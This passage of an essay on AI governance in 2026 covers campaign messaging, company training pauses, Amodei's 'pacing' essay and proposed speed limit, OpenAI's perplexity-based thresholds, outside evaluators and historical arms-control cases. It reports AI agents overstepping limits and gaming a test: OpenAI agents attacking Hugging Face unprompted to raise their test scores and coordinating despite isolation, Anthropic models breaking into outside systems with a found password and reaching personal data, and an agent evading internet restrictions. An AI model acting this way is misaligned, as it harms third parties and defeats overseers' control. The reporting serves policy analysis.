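Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for that foundation, tested which warnings might change this. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which in each set would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children did nearly as well and more consistently. Messages about extinction came last, behind those about inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

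The method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how many people would sign anything. The response to Coxon also suggests that a warning about extinction can get attention when it comes from an insider who has just quit. But attention doesn't necessarily lead to action, and a Fortune reporter complained that such posts leave people "anxious, and unsure what to do next". If campaigners switch to jobs and children, voters who are angry about unemployment may be satisfied with retraining schemes, and parents with age limits on chatbots, while the companies go on building superintelligence.

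### A person, a company, a practice or a goal

Campaigners disagree about whether to stigmatize the people building superintelligence or only their work. Miller wants to stigmatize individuals, because people judge other people more readily than they judge institutions or trends. Some critics who share his fears would condemn only the work, since someone who has been called evil has little reason to keep listening. Miller answered that ten years of polite conversation had achieved nothing, and that high salaries make the choice to do this work a personal one. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, whom Miller's proposal would target, said the proposal made him less willing to engage with people who held such views. Campaigners can easily shame him because he reads what they write, but he also works on making AI safe.

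Stigmatizing a company can punish it for being candid. After Hubinger's reply to Coxon, the writer Cal Newport published *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. His anger is understandable, but he directed it at the company whose staff had openly admitted the danger. Other companies could conclude that their own employees should say less.

Everyday practices are easier to stigmatize because people can see them. Schneider's *A case for AI taboos* proposes taboos against sending someone a chatbot's raw output and giving a bot a human name, among others. He notes that a taboo needs some penalty to work, and that people who post their AI chats already attract mockery. Norms like these could spread widely without slowing any training run, and a company could follow them while building superintelligence.

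FLI's statement targets the goal of building superintelligence, so it applies to every developer but not to ordinary AI products. Superintelligence was still a respectable ambition when FLI published the statement. Sutskever had named his company Safe Superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta called its new AI division Superintelligence Labs, apparently because it thought the name would attract talent. By September 2026 the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, was telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

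## The slowdown of 2026: from company pauses to a request for law

By the time Vance gave this advice, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own work, mostly because their models had broken into other organisations' computers. By the end of November both were asking for limits on the whole industry, and Anthropic wanted Congress to write them into law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

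In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

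The security breach did little damage, but Altman called it the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

That month, employees of frontier AI companies made a broader request. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,224 signatories when thezvi endorsed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it asked only for the ability to slow down later. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the FLI statement, went further, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and saying that companies had to coordinate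 to slow it.

### Pauses that followed incidents

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic had similar trouble. A mistake in tests with an outside partner gave four of its models internet access, and they got into real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. One model, unable to complete its task, found a stored password, used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system, and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

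In September OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. An agent in a training run had got round the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without permission, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. At the end of November, Webtekno reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

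The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What prompted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks or more | The Hugging Face attack |
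| August | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Its own models' break-ins |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Agents that evaded restrictions |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

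A pause after a break-in is weak evidence of a norm, because a company whose agents are attacking strangers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the model had not yet harmed any customer, though one that ignores its permissions would have been hard to sell to businesses. Anthropic's delay in November is the only one of the five that the company describes as unforced, and it still followed a summer of incidents.

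### The September essay

In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" as AI began to contribute to its own development. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he wanted to continue development under stronger safeguards, with a coordinated slowdown when necessary. He also thought the companies' voluntary policies might have to become mandatory standards.

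On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. *Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet, and he asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

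Amodei had not supported the pause that FLI proposed in 2023. He thought developers would have had no good use for the time, because models then could not plan or deceive well enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models had become a "gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He defined *pacing* as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and said it did not mean halting training.

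He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", without going into detail, according to Acessa's *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but neither he nor Musk promised to do anything. Altman also said that day that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*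 called this a dig at Anthropic. The statement committed OpenAI to little, since the company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a listing that raised $81 billion, the most on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced that the company had postponed the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a vast collection. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

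Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But he said in a note to the essay that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

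Anthropic meant to use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human values and intentions. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists some of the work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These are the company's own figures, but the staff transfers would set Anthropic back even if the delay did not, because many of those people had worked on making models more capable.

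Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the section of its share prospectus on risks to investors. It gave a narrower reason there, to protect weights and intellectual property from theft, and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company with a product worth billions of dollars might delay training just to prevent theft, without any concern for the public.

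Amodei announced two other restrictions on 30 November. Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until it was better at detecting misuse. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work would be exempt from the wait.

That exemption will be hard to apply, because safety research often makes models more capable too. For example, a technique that stops a model from cheating on its tests also makes it a better programmer. Anthropic decides whether a project counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

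Still, this was a change in Anthropic's position. In June it had offered to slow down only if every rival did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the company would accept evaluators even if its rivals didn't, but would take its other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the prospectus as treating AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. A month later Anthropic was delaying a model and slightly limiting its use of AI to improve AI, without asking anything of its rivals.

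### Will other companies copy it?

Amodei hopes other companies will follow Anthropic's example, and expects much of the pressure on them to come from hiring, as recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. In the November essay, he adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks a leading company influences the others more than a trailing one does, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

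Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that it exaggerates how much recruits care about safety. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has to fit its culture, which is a reason to praise its safety practices in an interview. The company that lost the recruit may then overestimate how much those practices mattered. He says this mistake would usually do good, but rivals could stop making it once they looked more closely at why people leave.

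The best example of imitation so far is Altman's promise about evaluators, which matched Amodei's and came too soon afterwards for a recruit to have passed on the idea. The promise was easy to understand and repeat, and refusing would have looked bad two months after the attack on Hugging Face. By early December no rival seems to have matched the six-week delay, although OpenAI could reply that it had already paused for longer, for reasons of its own making.

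### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They argued that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, so they wanted to limit how far AI may surpass people. The limit would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

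Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let a developer be careful without losing ground to its rivals, and cited the competitive disadvantage caused by their own pause in September, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports.

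They proposed setting the thresholds in terms of *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Pachocki had made the case for it on 22 November and published OpenAI's figures. Developers usually work with its logarithm, which they calculate by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

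Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores. The last column converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.8 | Over 45% |
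| A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.7 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction came with large changes in what the models could do, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He also doesn't know what will appear between 0.7 and 0.68, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. This uncertainty is a reason to agree on a limit before anyone reaches those scores, but it also makes the limit hard to set, because nobody can say which score is the last safe one.

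Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are not comparable, and a chain of thought makes a model more capable without changing its score. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining. A ceiling on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus still thought perplexity a better measure than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

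Outsiders cannot check the published scores, because the test data come from OpenAI's internal code. Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit, or say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they gave governments no particular role. In September, Pachocki had been more willing to involve governments.

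### Who could check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will necessarily know when it starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. The prospectus supports a delay of more than a month, but not the reasons Amodei later gave for it.

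Evaluators inside the company could do better. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The access did not include customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

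Other evaluators get much less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needed the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would see more and could publish without permission.

These terms were the result of bargaining. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, also because of trade secrets. Evaluators often need the information that a developer most wants to hide from competitors in order to judge the risk. A developer that chooses its own evaluators can also choose lenient ones.

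Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", adding that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is right about the scale, but checking whether a particular training run has started takes very little work. Six people with access to the internal systems could probably confirm the delay and the 14-day wait, if Anthropic asked them to and let them publish the result.

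From its work at Anthropic, METR estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of this.

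If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks and then resumed at double last year's rate, the company would still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at last year's rate over a year. Without the delay it would make 104 weeks' worth, so the delay would cancel a little under a quarter of the acceleration that Amodei says worries him.

### What went on sale in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. These releases did not break a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress. The company gave up a future model but still sold the models that earned revenue that quarter.

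In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four Gemini 4 models and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had praised the idea of pacing but did not visibly change its own pace. Sweijs and Romansky call this norm signalling when states do it.

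Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security, but implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Despite Musk's endorsement, his company xAI does not seem to have announced a delay. No Chinese developer seems to have announced one either. A rival that continues at full speed could use Anthropic's six weeks to catch up, as in the race model when one side pauses alone.

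### The share price

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been rewarding the company for its restraint, or they may have thought the restraint would cost it no money.

Neither conclusion is safe. Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus for five weeks. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The price was also already recovering from a fall. Profile puts it at $73.85 on 25 November, and it had risen by roughly a quarter, to about $92, by the last close before the essay. We can say only that the announcement did not frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else that was pushing the price up.

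### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, accused Amodei of seeking rules that only companies with large legal teams could meet. He argued that established developers would then write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not explained how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

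Tech Trenches makes a similar argument about cost. A company that has just raised $81 billion can pay for government tests and a wait of several months, while a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with far less money. Its author also points out that Anthropic's warnings this year kept arriving close to product launches and fundraising, though he concedes he cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

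Amodei's proposals address some objections. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which excludes most start-ups. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he opposes giving companies that comply immunity from lawsuits. A company trying to escape stricter regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The wait would also be hardest on developers that rely heavily on AI for their research, and Anthropic says that Claude already "leads" about a quarter of the company's research.

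Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. The draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would undo parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. A policy lead at the company soon promised to revise that language, and Amodei's essay took the opposite position six weeks after the first reports of the draft. The company may have changed its mind, or it may ask for less in private than in public. The text of its next bill should show which explanation is right.

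A rule can protect the public and still favour the companies that proposed it, so the charge of regulatory capture can be true whether or not the danger is real. A smaller rival's objection to the cost isn't evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

### Why Amodei wants a law

In the November essay Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One reason, which Altman and Brockman had given, is that a developer that slows down alone can't tell whether the others are doing the same. In the race model, this is the problem in the world of Trust, where each side would pause if it could be sure the other would too. A law that applied to every American developer would give them some of that assurance. It would also remove a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law. In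 September Amodei had asked for a government waiver to let them cooperate.

His outline for a law has five principles:

- developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it;
- government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models and could block their training, internal use or sale;
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees;
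- a speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement;
- regulators would stop models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the newest idea. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

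The length of the wait matters a great deal if AI becomes very fast at building better models. Even if each model could build its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, would allow 26. At present, training takes long enough to slow the process, and Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its successor unaided. The 14-day wait is therefore a small burden on Anthropic now, and it would do little to slow the rapid succession of models that he fears.

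Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. Leading developers already test their models, and he can't see how to write a reporting requirement that would stop an unwilling company from filling its risk report with harmless material. The power to block a model would meet that objection only if the regulator understood the model well enough to use that power.

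Amodei's answer to Chinese competition is to keep advanced chips out of China, and he backs three bills with that aim. He still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included China, since Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely would be a reason to refuse even then.

### Washington and Beijing

In September Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He preferred a voluntary agreement, and on 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

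The accord includes Meta and xAI, which had made no promise like Anthropic's about evaluators, and Amodei says it supports similar steps across the industry. But a visiting auditor can learn very different things from an evaluator who works in the building, and the accord doesn't slow anyone's training.

Congress had not taken up the speed limit when Amodei proposed it, and his essay named no bill, sponsor or committee. Members had been arguing for more than a year about whether federal law should override state laws. The bills from Sanders and Casar to prohibit superintelligence went well beyond anything Anthropic or OpenAI wanted.

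Alberto reports that the Chinese side called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given grounds for the accusation by asking China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips.

The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help if another swarm of agents attacked computers across a border. Neither arrangement limits what either country's companies may train. In September the two governments even used different names for the talks, which the United States called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China called the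 China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

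## What the cases share and where they differ

By early December 2026 the attack on Hugging Face had led to company pauses and two requests for limits, but not to any law that slowed AI development. Earlier cases give some idea of whether a law will follow, since a few voluntary limits became binding within three years and others never did.

Autonomous weapons and superintelligence are missing from the table because no leading army or developer has given them up.

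| Case | Who held back first | Cost to them | Clear line? | Could outsiders see a breach? | What prompted it | Who stayed out | Binding rule? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | United States, 1969 | Weapons it valued little | Partly; depends on intent | Rarely | Anger over chemical weapons | Few; the Soviet Union joined and cheated | Treaty signed within 3 years | Almost fully in the US |
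| Anti-satellite tests | United States, 2022 | Almost nothing | Yes | Yes | Russian test of 2021 | Russia, China, India | None after 4 years | So far |
| Landmines | United States (exports), 1992 | Some sales | Yes | Usually | Years of injuries | United States, Russia, China, India | Treaty after 5 years | Mostly, until five countries left |
| Use of nuclear weapons | United States, after 1945 | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Most nuclear states have not ruled out first use | None on nuclear states | Yes |
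| Recombinant DNA | Berg and colleagues, 1974 | Seven months' delay | Yes | On publication | A planned experiment | Nobody known | US funding rules after 2 years | Until rules replaced it |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists, 2015 | Little | Yes, with vague conditions | Often only after a birth | CRISPR | He Jiankui, later some startups | US spending law that year; Chinese criminal law after 5 | Mostly |
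| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists, 2024 | One project, mostly | For the end product | Doubtful | Their own analysis | Some laboratories | US funding rule after 19 months | So far; nobody can make one yet |
| Police facial recognition | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, 2020 | Little revenue | Disputed | Sometimes | Killing of George Floyd | Clearview, NEC and others | Local laws; EU limits in 2025 | Partly |
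| Sexual deepfakes | X, 2026, under pressure | A paid feature | Fairly | Once users share them | Grok outcry | Nudification sites | US law in 2025, before X acted; EU ban within a year | Too early to tell |
| AI for weapons | Google, 2018 | $9 million, perhaps much more | Partly | Partly | Staff protest | Palantir and others | None | Until 2025 |
| Two military uses of Claude | Anthropic, 2026 | Possibly billions of dollars | Fairly | No | Pentagon demand | OpenAI, xAI | None | So far |
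| AI in nuclear launch | Britain, 2022 | Nothing | Yes | No | No single event | Russia | None between states | As far as anyone knows |
| Grading chains of thought | Several developers, by 2025 | Little | In the slogan, not in most policies | No | OpenAI's experiment | xAI and Chinese developers made no pledge | None | With accidental breaches |
| Withheld models | OpenAI, 2019; Anthropic, 2026 | Ridicule; part of a lead | Yes | On release | Fear of misuse | Two students; a Chinese rival | None | Nine months; about two |
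| Promises to pause | Anthropic, 2023 | Nothing at first | At first | Partly | Fear of future models | DeepSeek, among others | Mainly publication and testing duties, after 2 years | Weakened by 2026 |
| Slower training | OpenAI, then Anthropic, 2026 | Weeks of training | Dates only | Evaluators inside could | Attack on Hugging Face | Google, xAI, Chinese developers | None yet | Unclear |

### Six proposed conditions

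Governments most readily agree to give up things they don't want. Biological weapons, mirror bacteria, heritable editing and sexual deepfakes all fit this pattern, as does the failure to agree on autonomous weapons, which armies do want. But the nuclear powers haven't signed a treaty on human control of launches, even though they would lose nothing by doing so. The United States also gave up almost nothing by making its anti-satellite pledge. The pledge stalled because Russia, China and India saw some value in keeping the option it ruled out, so whether a pledge spreads depends most on how much the countries yet to join value what they would give up.

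A weapon's usefulness does not by itself determine whether armies keep it. The CNAS review of arms control, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, weighs usefulness against horribleness. Chemical weapons force enemy troops to fight in gas masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim, yet most armies have given them up. Nuclear weapons are more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because no other weapon does the same job.

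A clear line between what is allowed and what is banned seems to help states keep a rule more than it helps turn a norm into law. Landmines have a clear line and a treaty banning them. Anti-satellite tests and nuclear use have equally clear lines but no treaty that binds the main powers, while the Biological Weapons Convention is law even though what it bans depends on intent. CNAS finds that states largely kept total bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, but dropped limits on how they could use submarines and bombers once a war made those limits inconvenient.

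Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. Among the cases here, the Grok outcry and He Jiankui's announcement fit best, since tougher law followed each. Landmines, biological weapons and mirror bacteria do not fit, because their rules came without a single shock. George Floyd's killing led to pledges but no federal law on facial recognition, and the attack on Hugging Face had led to no law after five months. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that governments can act swiftly. They signed it in 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, so it too may have been a response to a shock.

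The evidence that a leader must move first is weaker still. Nixon's pledge helped, and California's law on frontier developers built on policies that Anthropic had started. But no treaty followed when the United States led on limiting anti-satellite tests, and American law on sexual deepfakes came before any large company had given anything up. Canada led the landmine negotiations, and the United States never joined the treaty. A leader's example seems more likely to produce other voluntary promises than law.

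The presence of an institution ready to write the rule fits more of the cases. Negotiators in Geneva already had a British draft on biological weapons, the European Parliament had a bill open when the Grok images appeared, and American officials could add mirror bacteria to a policy in a footnote. But the institution also has to be one that objectors can't block. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have had an institution for over a decade, but any member can veto an agreement. The landmine campaign's allies had the same problem and set up their own negotiations.

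AI companies had no such institution at the end of 2026, though Congress could still act. Aditya Sinha claims in a New Indian Express column that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) stopped a proposed self-regulatory body that August by calling President Trump. They reportedly argued that it would entrench the three leading developers.

The sixth condition, verification, does not predict which norms become law. Governments signed the biological treaty quickly partly because it had no inspections to argue about. Outsiders can easily detect a breach of the anti-satellite pledge, but no treaty bans the tests. Verification has more effect on what a rule can cover, as the nuclear powers found when they tried to stop testing bombs.

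### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a nuclear test ban in the 1950s, when fallout from tests was alarming the public. A ban on all tests would have been hard to check, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Experts designed a monitoring system with more than 150 posts on land, ten on ships, special aircraft flights and on-site inspections, according to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union rejected the on-site inspections as espionage.

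The three powers stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. That moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. In September 1961 President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere (Arms Control Association). Other countries could detect those tests from a distance. The Soviet Union refused at first but changed its position after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In June 1963 Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The following month negotiators in Moscow agreed in only 12 days because leaving out underground tests had removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

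The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows them underground unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders (FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*), where neighbours could detect it. CNAS finds partial bans of this kind fragile, but this one's limits depend on where a bomb explodes, which is much easier to establish than why someone set it off.

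The powers reached this agreement by leaving underground tests out of it. They moved their tests underground and kept developing weapons. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. France and China did not sign. Better detection later made a wider ban possible, and in 1996 governments agreed to ban all tests and built a worldwide network of monitoring stations. That treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

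A similar rule for AI would cover the activities that are easiest to see. CNAS suggests, for example, that governments worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all of them, not just the autonomous ones, because an inspector can see a drone but not its software. For frontier models, the visible part is the hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. A limit on large training runs would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on use.

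A limit on computing power would also get weaker every year. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 times a year. At those rates, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take between about 1,700 and 33,000 in a year. Sinha makes a related objection to Amodei's speed limit, arguing that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside the way satellites can count missiles. Evaluators inside a company could count the days between models, so a speed limit needs on-site inspections, which the test ban did not.

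### How an actor can prove it is holding back

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. They are concerned with how a country uses AI and not with whether it builds it, but a developer that claims to be slowing down faces much the same problem. They describe four kinds of costly signal:

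- *tying hands*, where an actor pays only if it breaks its word, as with the reputation that Anthropic staked on its 2023 promise to pause;
- *sunk costs*, which it pays at once whatever it does later, such as six weeks of delay;
- *installment costs*, which it goes on paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad;
- *reducible costs*, which it pays at once and recovers by keeping its word, such as money in escrow.

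Patell and Guest think sunk and installment costs work badly when the potential gain is enormous, because an aggressive state would accept those costs too and then take the gain. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's delay shows that the company will give something up but does not change what the company could gain by racing in January. Reducible costs are more promising, though none of the cases in the table used them.

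An actor's intentions can also change, as American landmine policy did with each new president and Anthropic's promise did in February 2026. A commitment is stronger if it removes the option itself. Finland destroyed its mines and will have to wait until about 2028 for new ones, even though it has left the treaty. AI developers have no equivalent to destroying a stockpile, because weights are easy to copy and, as Barnett points out, a state may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. A developer can more easily prove that it has not yet trained a model, at least to someone who can see its computers.

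Weak signals may still be useful. Patell and Guest point out that a rival unsure of the other side's intentions may need only a little more confidence, not proof. The same is true of rivals in an assurance game, who need only some confidence in each other.

### The argument that restraint backfires

Even people who want AI development to stop doubt that one country should stop alone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose institute has proposed an international halt, argues that if the leading country stopped, the second would catch up and carry on as before. The most careful would slow down, letting the most reckless get ahead. Researchers might also move to countries where the work was still legal, and companies there could undercut those that paid for safety.

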